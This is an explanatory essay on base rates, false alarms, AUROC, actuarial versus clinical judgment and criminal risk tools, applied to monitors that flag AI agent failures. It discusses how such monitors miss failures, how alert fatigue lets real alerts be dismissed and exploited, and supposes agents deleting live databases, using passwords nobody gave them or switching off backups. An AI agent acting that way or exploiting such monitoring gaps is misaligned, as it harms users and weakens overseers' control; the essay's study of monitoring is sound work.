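The psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) studied this problem in the tests clinicians used to classify patients, in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They argued that a test is worth using only if it produces more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. If 90% of patients don't have a condition, a clinician who says that nobody has it is right 90% of the time without testing anyone. Published studies almost never gave base rates, so readers usually couldn't tell whether a test met this standard. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen also noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse sensitivity with precision, as if a sign found in 90% of people with a condition must be right 90% of the times it appears.

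Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, gives an example in which a test sign detects 85% of psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where 10% are psychotic, the sign misses 15 of the 100 psychotic patients and wrongly flags 135 of the 900 others, for a total of 150 errors. Calling nobody psychotic would produce only 100. Changing a test so that it detects more cases can also increase total errors. In another of Meehl's examples, an index detects 20% more schizophrenic patients than before, but its false-positive rate rises by 5%. If both figures are percentage points and 10% of a clinic's patients are schizophrenic, the changed index finds 20 more of them per 1,000 patients but wrongly flags 45 more people.

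When the condition is the less common outcome, a test reduces the number of errors only if its precision is above 50%, because each true flag removes an error and each false flag adds one, compared with never flagging anyone. The monitor in the table narrowly fails this standard at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100,000, it makes 1,001 errors in a million episodes, while a company that flagged nothing would make 10.

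Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, is misleading for the same reason. The monitor is 99.9% accurate, but a rule that calls every episode harmless is 99.999% accurate and catches no failures. Accuracy also gives false alarms and missed failures equal weight, though a developer might gladly read 1,000 harmless records to prevent nine database deletions. Meehl notes in a footnote that the inequalities can be adjusted when one kind of error is worse than the other.

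Meehl also describes an outpatient clinic that had treated about 5,000 people over eight years without a suicide, so scoring its patients' tests for suicide risk was of doubtful value, however skilled the psychologists were. *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* later followed 4,800 people admitted to a veterans' hospital. Many of the measures correlated substantially with later suicides or attempts, yet every method of identifying individuals missed many cases and wrongly flagged far too many patients. The study attributed these errors to both the low base rate and the weakness of the tests.

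### How few false alarms are few enough?

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated how low the false-positive rate would have to be for software that detects break-ins on a computer network. The hypothetical network has a couple of dozen users and produces a million log records a day. Axelsson groups these into 100,000 events of ten records each and supposes that two of the events are break-ins.

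If the software wrongly flags 1 harmless event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day. Even if it catches both break-ins, its precision is only 2%. Reducing the false-positive rate to 1 in 100,000 leaves one false alarm a day and raises precision to about 66%. At that rate, lowering sensitivity to a more realistic 70% only reduces precision to 58%. The false-positive rate therefore affects precision far more than sensitivity does here, and Axelsson recommends comparing the number of false alarms with the expected number of break-ins rather than with the number of harmless events.

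When Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests, several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. The best came close to the requirement, but in the most ambitious test, detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors.

The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as one case. Suppose a monitor checks every step of an agent's work and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps. If its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alert in 18% of harmless episodes that last 200 steps. A developer who mistook the 0.1% for a rate per episode would expect false alerts in only 0.1% of those episodes.

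### Why good test scores hide the problem

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing detectors across different test sets but can't show how many alerts will be false in use. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. They take a lie-detector test with an assumed AUROC of 0.90, which the Council considered better than real polygraphs are likely to achieve. The Council found a median of 0.86 in laboratory data, where conditions are more favourable than in real screening.

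| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 84% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% | 99.5% |

Both rows describe the same test with the same AUROC. Raising the threshold increases precision tenfold, but the test then misses six more spies. Its accuracy at the higher threshold is 99.5%, but passing all 10,000 employees without testing them would be 99.9% accurate.

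Two detectors with the same AUROC can also perform very differently at practical thresholds. Suppose monitor A ranks 80% of failures above every harmless episode and scores the other 20% no differently from harmless ones. Monitor B spreads all failures evenly among the highest-scoring fifth of harmless episodes. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, A catches 80% of failures and B catches 0.5%. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, and most of B's score comes from thresholds that would flag more than a fifth of harmless episodes.

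Precision measured on a test set can be just as misleading, because developers usually include many failures in test sets. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well AI models spot faulty references in scientific papers, such as invented articles or real titles with the wrong authors. Each case is one reference, not an episode. About 54% of the references in the main test set were faulty, compared with an assumed 2% in papers submitted to a conference.

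| Model | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision at 54% faulty | Precision at 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 87% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 71% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 61% | 3% |

With GPT-5.1, an editor checking 10,000 references would receive about 170 correct flags and 4,000 false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.93 in the same test, but its precision at a 2% base rate was about 10%. The models' precision ranking is the same at both base rates because it depends only on the ratio of sensitivity to false-positive rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision even though it misses more than half of the faulty references.

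These are not the newest models, and a better one could have a much lower false-positive rate. A single model's rate can also change with the test references and over time. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41% to 76% when the genuine references came from 2024 and 2025 instead of 2021 to 2023, because it tended to label unfamiliar papers as fake. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7% to 15% between May and September 2026, with the same model name and prompt. Its sensitivity also rose, but its precision at a 2% base rate fell from about 18% to 11%.

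For rare failures, a developer should report a monitor's sensitivity at fixed, low false-positive rates, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, its expected precision at a stated base rate, and the number of harmless episodes in the test. The number of harmless episodes matters because, by the rule of three, a monitor that raises no false alerts in 1,000 of them could still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 false alerts in a million harmless episodes.

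Reporting the share of cleared episodes that were harmless is much less useful. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, that share could exceed 99.999% even for a monitor that misses nine failures in ten.

### Checking the alerts again

A second check on each alert can remove most of the false ones. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first monitor and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. It then confirms about 8 of the 9 real alerts and about 1 of the 1,000 false ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 89%, because the second check multiplies the odds of a failure by 900, as the first did. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%, because both checks must flag a failure.

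This result depends almost entirely on the two checks making independent mistakes. If the second check always makes the same decision as the first, it confirms all 1,009 alerts, and precision stays at 0.9%. Even a small overlap in their mistakes greatly reduces precision. The table assumes that the second check still confirms 90% of the real alerts.

| False alerts that the second check confirms | False alerts left | Precision |
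|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent mistakes) | 1 | 89% |
| 1% | 10 | 45% |
| 10% | 100 | 7% |

Two language models that read the same record will probably share some mistakes. For example, if a user has asked an agent to test a company's defences, both models may mistake the authorised attack for a real one. A check that uses different evidence, such as the state of the files or the user's written permission, is more likely to make different mistakes. A developer can measure the overlap by running the second check on alerts that people have already found to be false.

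Doctors often follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one that costs more or is more invasive. The National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph had no such follow-up test. It saw good theoretical reasons for combining several screening methods in sequence, but found no serious research on doing so for security screening.

Extra checks can also increase false positives if failing any one of them is enough to raise a flag. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 look up references in three databases, its sensitivity rose from 84% to 97%, but its false-positive rate rose from 41% to 48%. At a 2% base rate, its precision remained 4%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks many genuine papers.

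Detection worked much better when a program called bibtex-updater first compared each reference with bibliographic records and passed only the uncertain ones to GPT-5.1. Together they caught 97% of the faulty references with a false-positive rate of 3.9%, for a precision of about 34% at a 2% base rate. On a second test set, precision fell to about 25%. Kim and colleagues treat such results as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

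### Looking where failures are more common

Another way to raise precision is to monitor a group with a higher base rate. Doctors do this when they test people with symptoms rather than the whole population, as Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains. The article contrasts this with police in Cardiff, who used face-recognition software to scan about 170,000 football fans in 2017. The software flagged 2,470 people as possible suspects, 2,297 of them wrongly.

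Suppose all 10 failures in the million episodes occur among 10,000 episodes in which an agent can alter a live database. If the company monitors only those, the base rate is 1 in 1,000. The monitor still catches 9 of the failures but produces only about 10 false alerts, so precision rises to 47%.

This works only if the group contains most of the failures. If it contains five of the ten, the monitor will catch four or five of them and miss the five outside the group. The US Department of Energy faced this trade-off when it narrowed its polygraph programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that the programme shrank from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500. If the National Research Council's 10 hypothetical spies all belonged to a group of 2,500, the looser threshold would catch 8 of them along with about 400 loyal employees.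 Precision would rise from 0.5% to 2%.

The gain also disappears if the monitor was already using the feature that defines the group. Suppose its 1,000 false alerts all came from the 10,000 database episodes because it used access to a live database as a warning sign. Its false-positive rate in that group is then 10%, not 0.1%. Monitoring only that group saves computing time but produces the same 9 real alerts and 1,000 false ones, so precision doesn't improve. Developers therefore need to measure the false-positive rate again within any group they choose.

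### What an unlikely alert can justify

A low-precision alert may still be worth acting on if the action is cheap. Let r be the risk that an episode is a failure, given the alert. Let C_false be the cost of acting on a harmless episode, and C_miss the net loss from failing to act on a real failure. The expected loss from acting is (1 − r) × C_false, and the expected loss from doing nothing is r × C_miss. Acting is better when

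r × C_miss > (1 − r) × C_false

which rearranges to

r > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm and a missed failure are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the precision above which a test reduces the number of errors. The formula also gives the 25% threshold in Höltgen's umbrella example.

Suppose that pausing briefly for the user to confirm the agent's next step costs $2 of the user's time and prevents a $10,000 loss if the episode is a real failure. The threshold for pausing is then about 0.02%, well below the 0.9% chance that an alert is right. Pausing all 1,009 flagged episodes would cost about $2,000 and prevent $90,000 in losses. Suspending the customer's account might prevent the same loss but cost $5,000 whenever the customer had done nothing wrong, which raises the threshold to 33%. Suspending every flagged account would cost about $5 million to prevent the same $90,000.

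The monitor is useful here even though 99% of its alerts are false. Without it, the company could pause all million episodes, but this would cost $2 million to prevent at most $100,000 of losses. But if each failure cost more than about $200,000, pausing every episode would be worthwhile even without a monitor. When failures are very costly, requiring confirmation every time may make more sense than searching for a better detector.

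The formula's accuracy depends on estimates of the harm done by failures and by pauses. Companies rarely know how much harm a failure would do before one happens, and each pause may do more harm than the last if users learn to approve every request without reading it.

Reviewing the record is often sensible when the risk is too high to ignore but too low to justify a severe measure. *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* describes a similar choice for doctors, who can order a test, start treatment or do nothing. The National Research Council concluded that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation and never be grounds for action against an employee. Kim and colleagues take the same view of references flagged as faulty, because a flag is an accusation against a named author and is usually wrong.

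### How many alerts can people read?

If reading one flagged record takes ten minutes, reviewing all 1,009 alerts would take about 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour days, and find nine failures. A company handling ten million episodes a day would need about 210 full-time reviewers for this one kind of failure.

If the reviewers have time for only 100 of the 1,009 alerts and choose them at random, they will find about one failure on average. The process then catches only about 9% of failures, even though the monitor flags 90% of them. Reviewers will find more by starting with the highest-scoring alerts, provided that real failures tend to score higher than false alarms. This is equivalent to raising the threshold until the monitor flags about 100 episodes in a million. The false-positive rate must then be about 0.01%, and the number of failures the company can find depends on the monitor's sensitivity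 at that rate.

Kim and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a detector according to the base rate, how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and how many alerts reviewers can handle. They favour a low false-positive rate when failures are rare and reviewers are scarce. A more sensitive detector can be better, despite its extra false alarms, when a miss would be very harmful or there are enough reviewers to check the alerts.

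Reviewers may stop paying attention to alerts if too many are false, even when they have time to check them all. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would lose faith in a system well before half of its alarms were false. If reviewers start dismissing alerts without reading them carefully, they will also dismiss some of the real ones. Attackers can exploit this habit. Axelsson mentions old advice to burglars to break in during a building's normal working hours, when guards are so used to false alarms that they may not react to a real one.

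## Do formulas judge single cases better than experts?

A reviewer can judge a flagged episode by weighing the record as a whole, which psychologists call *clinical judgment*, or by noting certain facts and combining them with a fixed rule, which they call *actuarial judgment*. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, mostly in predictions about patients, students and prisoners. The rules have usually done at least as well as the experts, often with less information.

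### Gathering facts and combining them

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl distinguished the kind of information a forecaster has from the way the forecaster combines it. A psychologist's impression of a patient is information, just as a test score is, and a formula can use either once someone has written it down. Meehl asked whether clinical judgment or a formula predicts better from the same facts. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, also treat the two methods as ways of combining data, whatever its source.

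A formula may depend on the experts it competes with. In 1941, Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. Many items were psychiatrists' impressions, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The psychiatric staff also made their own forecasts at a conference before treatment. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) gives the results for five grades of improvement, which combine to about 81% correct for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists over all 343 patients.

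Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a similar result in medicine. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival, so the doctors had identified useful features but combined them poorly.

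In his book, Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between formulas and clinicians. He counted only one as a win for the clinicians, and a later correction to that study's statistics made it a tie.

### The score after 136 studies

Many psychologists disliked this conclusion and set out to test it, so by the 1990s there was far more evidence. Grove and colleagues searched for English-language studies, from the 1920s onward, that compared human and mechanical predictions of behaviour or health. They left out studies that applied the two methods to different people, because one method might have had easier cases, and studies that gave the formula facts the experts lacked. This left 136 studies with 617 comparisons, and they took the median difference within each study as its result.

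Grove and Meehl counted a win only when the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% correct against 50%.

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 64 | 47% |
| No clear difference | 64 | 47% |
| Experts clearly more accurate | 8 | 6% |

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas rarely did worse than experts, but they did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the method of analysis.

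Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where experts do better, but the eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common and came from no particular field or profession. Experts with more training or experience did little better against the formulas than novices did.

A later meta-analysis of predictions by mental health practitioners covered 67 studies from 56 years of research. In its most stringent comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinical judgment. The advantage varied with the type of prediction, the formula and the amount of information available. For violence by people with mental disorders, actuarial methods outperformed clinical ones in research from 1970 to 2000, but the accuracy of both improved only a little over those decades. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues found in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*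 that predictions of job performance and grades were consistently and substantially less accurate when people combined the data by judgment than when they used a formula.

### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

People don't apply their own standards consistently. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) measured how much this inconsistency reduces their accuracy, using the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients. Each profile had 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every profile from least to most psychotic, and Goldberg compared their ratings with the hospitals' diagnoses.

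Goldberg then fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, using a weighted sum of the 11 scores with weights chosen to match those ratings as closely as possible. The fitting used no diagnoses, so the formula contained no information about patients that the psychologist lacked. Even so, the formulas had an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists. According to Dawes, 26 of the 29 psychologists did worse than the formulas fitted to their ratings.

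An equation from earlier research on judgment shows where the gain comes from. A judge's accuracy, r, is

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the two sums, so it is high when the judge gives the scores roughly the right weights. C measures any valid insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that a high score matters only in combination with another.

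For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first term is about 0.24 and the second about 0.05, and their sum is close to the observed 0.28. The model of the judge is perfectly consistent, so its Rₛ is 1, which raises the first term to 0.31 and reduces the second to zero. Replacing the psychologist with the model therefore gains 0.07 from consistency and loses 0.05 of real insight.

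Goldberg blames the inconsistency on boredom, tiredness, illness and distraction, which can lead a clinician to rate the same profile differently on different days. Averaging the psychologists' ratings also removes much of this inconsistency. The mean rating of all 29 correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, slightly better than a model of that mean. But a simple formula based on the actual diagnoses reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best single psychologist.

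Experts also get little chance to improve, because they seldom find out how their cases ended. When they do, their own actions may have affected the result. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a poor tip from certain customers, serves them less attentively and then gets one. Better feedback may not be enough either. In an earlier study by Goldberg, judges learned immediately whether each of 861 judgments was right, and they still did much worse than a formula that gave four variables equal weight.

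### Equal weights

Dawes calls a formula *improper* if its weights are not the statistically optimal ones. The weights may come from imitating an expert, guessing, or treating every factor as equally important. Dawes illustrates the problem such formulas solve with two applicants to graduate school, one with an entrance exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the other with 680 and 3.7.

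Adding the raw numbers would be meaningless, because the grades would barely affect the total. Suppose applicants average 650 on the exam with a standard deviation of 50, and 3.5 in their grades with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first applicant is then 2 standard deviations above average on the exam and 1 below on grades, for a total of 1.0. The second is 0.6 above on the exam and 1 above on grades, for a total of 1.6, and so ranks higher.

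Dawes compared equal weights with other methods in several studies. Each figure in the table is a correlation with the true outcome. The "random" formulas gave each factor a random weight in a direction fixed in advance. The last column shows how well regression, which estimates the best weights from past cases, predicted new ones.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
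|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even formulas with random weights predicted better than the judges in all four rows. The 0.19 in the last row is shaky, because only 23 of the 111 students had comparable ratings from the admissions committee. The random-weight formulas also did about as well as the models of the judges, or better. This suggests that experts contribute mainly by picking the right factors and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

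Regression clearly beat equal weights only in the first row, which had data on 861 patients and 11 scores. The grade predictions used 10 factors and only 90 students. According to Dawes, regression needs at least about 15 or 20 cases per factor, because with fewer, the estimated weights fit chance patterns in the sample and predict new cases worse than equal weights do.

Changing the weights usually makes little difference to a ranking. If exam scores and grades are uncorrelated, a formula that counts the exam double has a correlation of 0.95 with one that counts both equally. But doubling the exam's weight reverses the decision between our two applicants, since the first now scores 3.0 and the second 2.2. A formula can rank a large pool well even though how it orders two close cases depends on a nearly arbitrary choice of weights.

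A formula with only one factor can sometimes predict better than most experts. In a study of bank lending that Dawes discusses, 43 loan officers tried to identify which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average they classified 74% correctly. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, used alone, classified 80% correctly, and only nine of the officers did better.

### The broken leg

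Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to relying on formulas. If a formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but we then learn that the professor has a broken leg in a hip cast, anyone would ignore the formula. Broken legs may be too rare for the formula's designers to include, but there are many kinds of rare fact, and together they could affect many cases.

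Grove and Meehl point out that when the expert and the formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If experts were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formula overall, but they did so in only 8 of the 136 studies. Grove and Meehl conclude that experts' departures from the formula tend to be wrong. That conclusion is too strong for the 64 studies that ended in a tie, where the departures must have been right about as often as they were wrong.

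The argument also allows that experts can sometimes be right to override a formula, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge, because many disagreements come from inconsistency and not from some special fact. Say an expert disagrees with a formula in 100 cases with a yes-or-no outcome. In 20 of them the expert has spotted something unusual and is right 15 times. In the other 80, the expert has weighed the ordinary facts differently and is right 30 times. Overall, the expert is right 45 times and the formula 55 times. But following the expert in the 20 unusual cases and the formula in the other 80 would be better than relying on either alone. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

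They recommend that experts override a formula only when the reason is very strong. A broken leg qualifies because anyone can verify it and everyone knows what it prevents. A parole board's sense that a prisoner has changed is much harder to verify, and its effect on what the prisoner will do is much less certain. For a coding agent, a comparable fact might be that it has no permission to alter the live database, which makes a deletion very unlikely as long as the permission system works.

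### Were the contests fair, and do they matter?

In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the information the formula had and more, and the formula never had more than the experts. Some clinicians object that the studies denied them the information they normally use, which is true of Goldberg's psychologists, who saw only test profiles. But the college counsellors in a 1943 study by Sarbin had each new student's entrance test score and high school record, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview. A formula that used only the test score and school record predicted female students' grades about as well as the counsellors did, and male students' grades better.

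Formulas are worth using even when they only match experts' accuracy, because they cost less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. A company that judges thousands of episodes a day would also notice a small gain in accuracy, so formulas' average advantage of 10% can matter there, though some critics call it too small.

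The low accuracy of both methods is a more serious concern. When Dawes proposed a formula for graduate admissions, a dean replied that its correlation with later success was only 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the committee, and that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that a correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation between students and 0.2 for only 4%, and that nobody had shown that the other 84% could be predicted. Some of it may be luck, like the differences between two runs of the same AI system on the same task, and even a better expert could not predict that part.

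Clinicians have also argued that statistics describe groups and can't apply to a unique person. Grove and Meehl give two counterexamples. In the first, a patient asks how often an operation succeeds and how many people die from it. A surgeon who replied that the patient is unique, and not a mere statistic, would be dodging the question. In the second, a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once can choose between a revolver with one live round in six chambers and one with five. The choice clearly matters, even though there will be only one shot. Both examples show that a group's rate is relevant to a single decision, although it can't distinguish one member of the group from another.

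### Structured professional judgment

Forensic psychologists, who assess people for courts and prisons, have developed a compromise called *structured professional judgment*. The assessor rates a person on a fixed list of risk factors supported by research, then decides the overall level of risk without adding up the ratings. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* describes the dispute that followed. Supporters of the method argue it is as accurate as an actuarial tool and more useful for managing risk, while supporters of actuarial tools cite the research that began with Meehl.

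With a fixed list, every assessor considers the same facts, which should remove some inconsistency. But assessors still weigh those facts themselves, and Dawes's evidence suggests that this is what people do worst. Researchers can test whether the weighing improves accuracy by checking whether the assessors' conclusions predict outcomes better than a plain sum of their own ratings.

The claim about managing risk is stronger. A formula based on age and past convictions may predict violence well without suggesting how to prevent it, whereas a list that includes drinking or unstable housing includes things a case worker can help change. But as Grove and Meehl point out, anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will make a bad outcome less likely, and that prediction can also be tested.

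### What a formula needs

Meehl's result depends on the kind of problem. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives conditions that include a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and a comparison based on average performance over many cases. Predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend within two years meets these conditions, but working out what an agent is trying to do does not.

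Someone also has to record how cases turn out. Grove and Meehl say this takes little effort, since a clinic that makes predictions every day can have a trainee count the right and wrong ones until there are a few hundred cases. Recording outcomes is harder for an AI developer whose reviewers read only flagged episodes, because failures that nobody flagged go into the records as harmless. A formula fitted to those records will count the warning signs of those failures as signs of safety.

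The number of past cases limits how finely a formula can divide them. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 possible combinations, so 3,000 cases would average about three per combination. The sociologist Burgess had records of 3,000 Illinois parolees in the earliest study of this kind, from 1928. Rather than divide them by combination, he counted how many of 21 factors were favourable, giving each factor equal weight. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting which parolees would succeed, but much worse at predicting which would fail.

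Finally, future cases have to resemble past ones. Grove and Meehl advise rechecking a formula after several years, or after a major change such as a new probation law. They add that experts' habits also go out of date. AI developers may need to recheck far more often, because they replace their models every few months and a new model may fail in new ways.

Grove and Meehl note that a computer-printed interpretation of a personality test is not automatically a statistical prediction. The same is true of a language model's estimate of danger from an agent's record. Unless someone has fitted or checked its scores against real outcomes, the model resembles an expert who has had no feedback, and it may also give different answers to the same record. The 136 studies are therefore not evidence that such a model will outperform a human reviewer.

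### When there are almost no past cases

Most of this evidence concerns fairly common outcomes. In Goldberg's study, for instance, 47% of the patients were psychotic. A developer may have only two or three examples of a failure that happens once in 100,000 episodes, which is too few to fit a formula or to test whether an expert does better.

Suppose a company has records of two database deletions and describes every episode by 10,000 yes-or-no features, each present in 1% of episodes. Even if no feature was related to deletions, about one would be present in both cases by chance (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1). A formula fitted to these records could treat that feature as a perfect warning sign. An engineer who knows how databases work might see that it was irrelevant, which would give them an advantage over the formula. But two memorable incidents can also mislead an engineer, and with so few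 cases nobody could measure how often that happens.

Goldberg designed the method of modelling judges for situations where outcomes are rarely known. One of his examples is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates the danger to each caller but only occasionally learns what happened. A formula fitted to the psychologist's ratings needs no outcomes and would apply the same standards to every caller, but it would also reproduce any mistaken belief the psychologist holds about which signs matter. To show that such models work, Goldberg had to test them where outcomes were known, and he assumed that the result would carry over to places where they were not.

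Dawes suggests weighting predictors equally when no one can measure the outcome. Engineers could list a few warning signs, such as an agent using a password that nobody gave it or switching off a backup, and count how many appear in each episode. They wouldn't need data on past failures, but they would need to be right about which signs point to danger. A company could use the count to decide which records to read first, but not to estimate the probability of failure. An episode with three warning signs might have a 1 in 50 chance of failing or a 1 in 50,000 chance, and a $2 pause to prevent a $10,000 loss would be justified only in the first case.

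## How accurately do criminal-justice tools predict who will reoffend?

Courts and prisons have long records of how earlier cases turned out, unlike a developer with only two recorded database deletions. Officials in many countries use these records to score people on their risk of committing another crime, and judges and parole boards may see the scores when they decide on bail, sentences or release. Reoffending is also fairly common, with base rates often between 10% and 50%, so the rare-event problem is much easier for these tools than for a monitor looking for one failure in 100,000 episodes.

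### From facts to a risk band

The Public Safety Assessment, which many US courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, is one of the simpler tools. It uses nine facts, including the defendant's age, past convictions and missed court dates, and requires no interview. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a separate warning for violence. The court-date score uses only four of the nine facts.

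| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge already pending | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |
| A missed court date more than two years ago | 1 |

A defendant with a pending charge, an earlier conviction and one missed court date last year has 4 points, which the tool converts to a score of 4 out of 6. The developers based the points on past cases, but each court decides what to do with a defendant who scores 4.

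Equivant, the company that owns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), keeps the tool's formula secret. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest, such as whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. One model predicts any new crime and another predicts violent crime. Each gives a score from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The scores are deciles, so an 8 means that someone is in the eighth tenth of a comparison group ranked from lowest to highest risk, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending.

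Nobody can observe every crime, so researchers usually count new arrests or convictions within a fixed period, often two years. These counts miss people who reoffend without being caught, and arrest counts wrongly include people whom the police arrest by mistake.

### What the reviews found

Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, combined 73 samples from 13 countries, covering nine common tools and nearly 25,000 people. For the tools that predict violence, they counted a moderate or high risk rating as a flag. These tools flagged 92% of the people who later committed violence, but also 64% of those who didn't. Across samples, a median of 41% of flagged people later committed violence, and a median of 91% of people rated low risk did not.

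The 91% is high partly because most people in these samples, where the median base rate of violence was 32%, did not offend. Applying the sensitivity and false-positive rate to 1,000 people at that base rate gives results close to the reported medians.

| Rating | Later violent | Not violent | Share violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high | 294 | 435 | 40% |
| Low | 26 | 245 | 10% |

A flag therefore raises a person's estimated risk only from 32% to 40%, while a low rating reduces it to 10%. The tools are better at finding people who are unlikely to be violent, though only about a quarter of the 1,000 are rated low. Fazel and colleagues suggest using the tools to screen out low-risk people and advise against detaining or releasing anyone on the score alone. Counting only high ratings as flags would produce fewer false alarms but more misses.

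The violence tools had a median AUROC of 0.72, which is within the range for well-known scores that predict heart disease. But a false alarm from a violence tool can keep someone locked up, a more serious harm than the unnecessary prescription that may follow a false alarm from a heart score. The review also found that formulas based on a person's history did no better than structured professional judgment. Older research, which compared formulas with unaided experts, would suggest a worse result for the human assessors.

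A later review, *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022), covers 36 studies with almost 600,000 participants. Its main analysis uses only the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and did not involve the tool's developers, because small studies and developers' own studies tended to report better results. AUROC in these studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The most widely used tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), scored between 0.58 and 0.69.

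Even these figures may be unreliable, since the reviewers judged 14 of the 16 studies to have a high risk of bias. One common reason was that US researchers could usually see only one state's records, so anyone who reoffended in another state would be counted as not having reoffended.

Even less is known about calibration. Only two of the 36 studies reported it, both for Static-99, a tool that predicts sexual offences. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were, and in the other 1.3 times as many. If a tool overstates every risk by a factor of 1.9, only 10% of the people it scores at 19% reoffend. AUROC can't detect this kind of error, because dividing every risk by 1.9 leaves the ranking unchanged. A court that wants to detain only people above a certain risk needs the risks themselves to be accurate.

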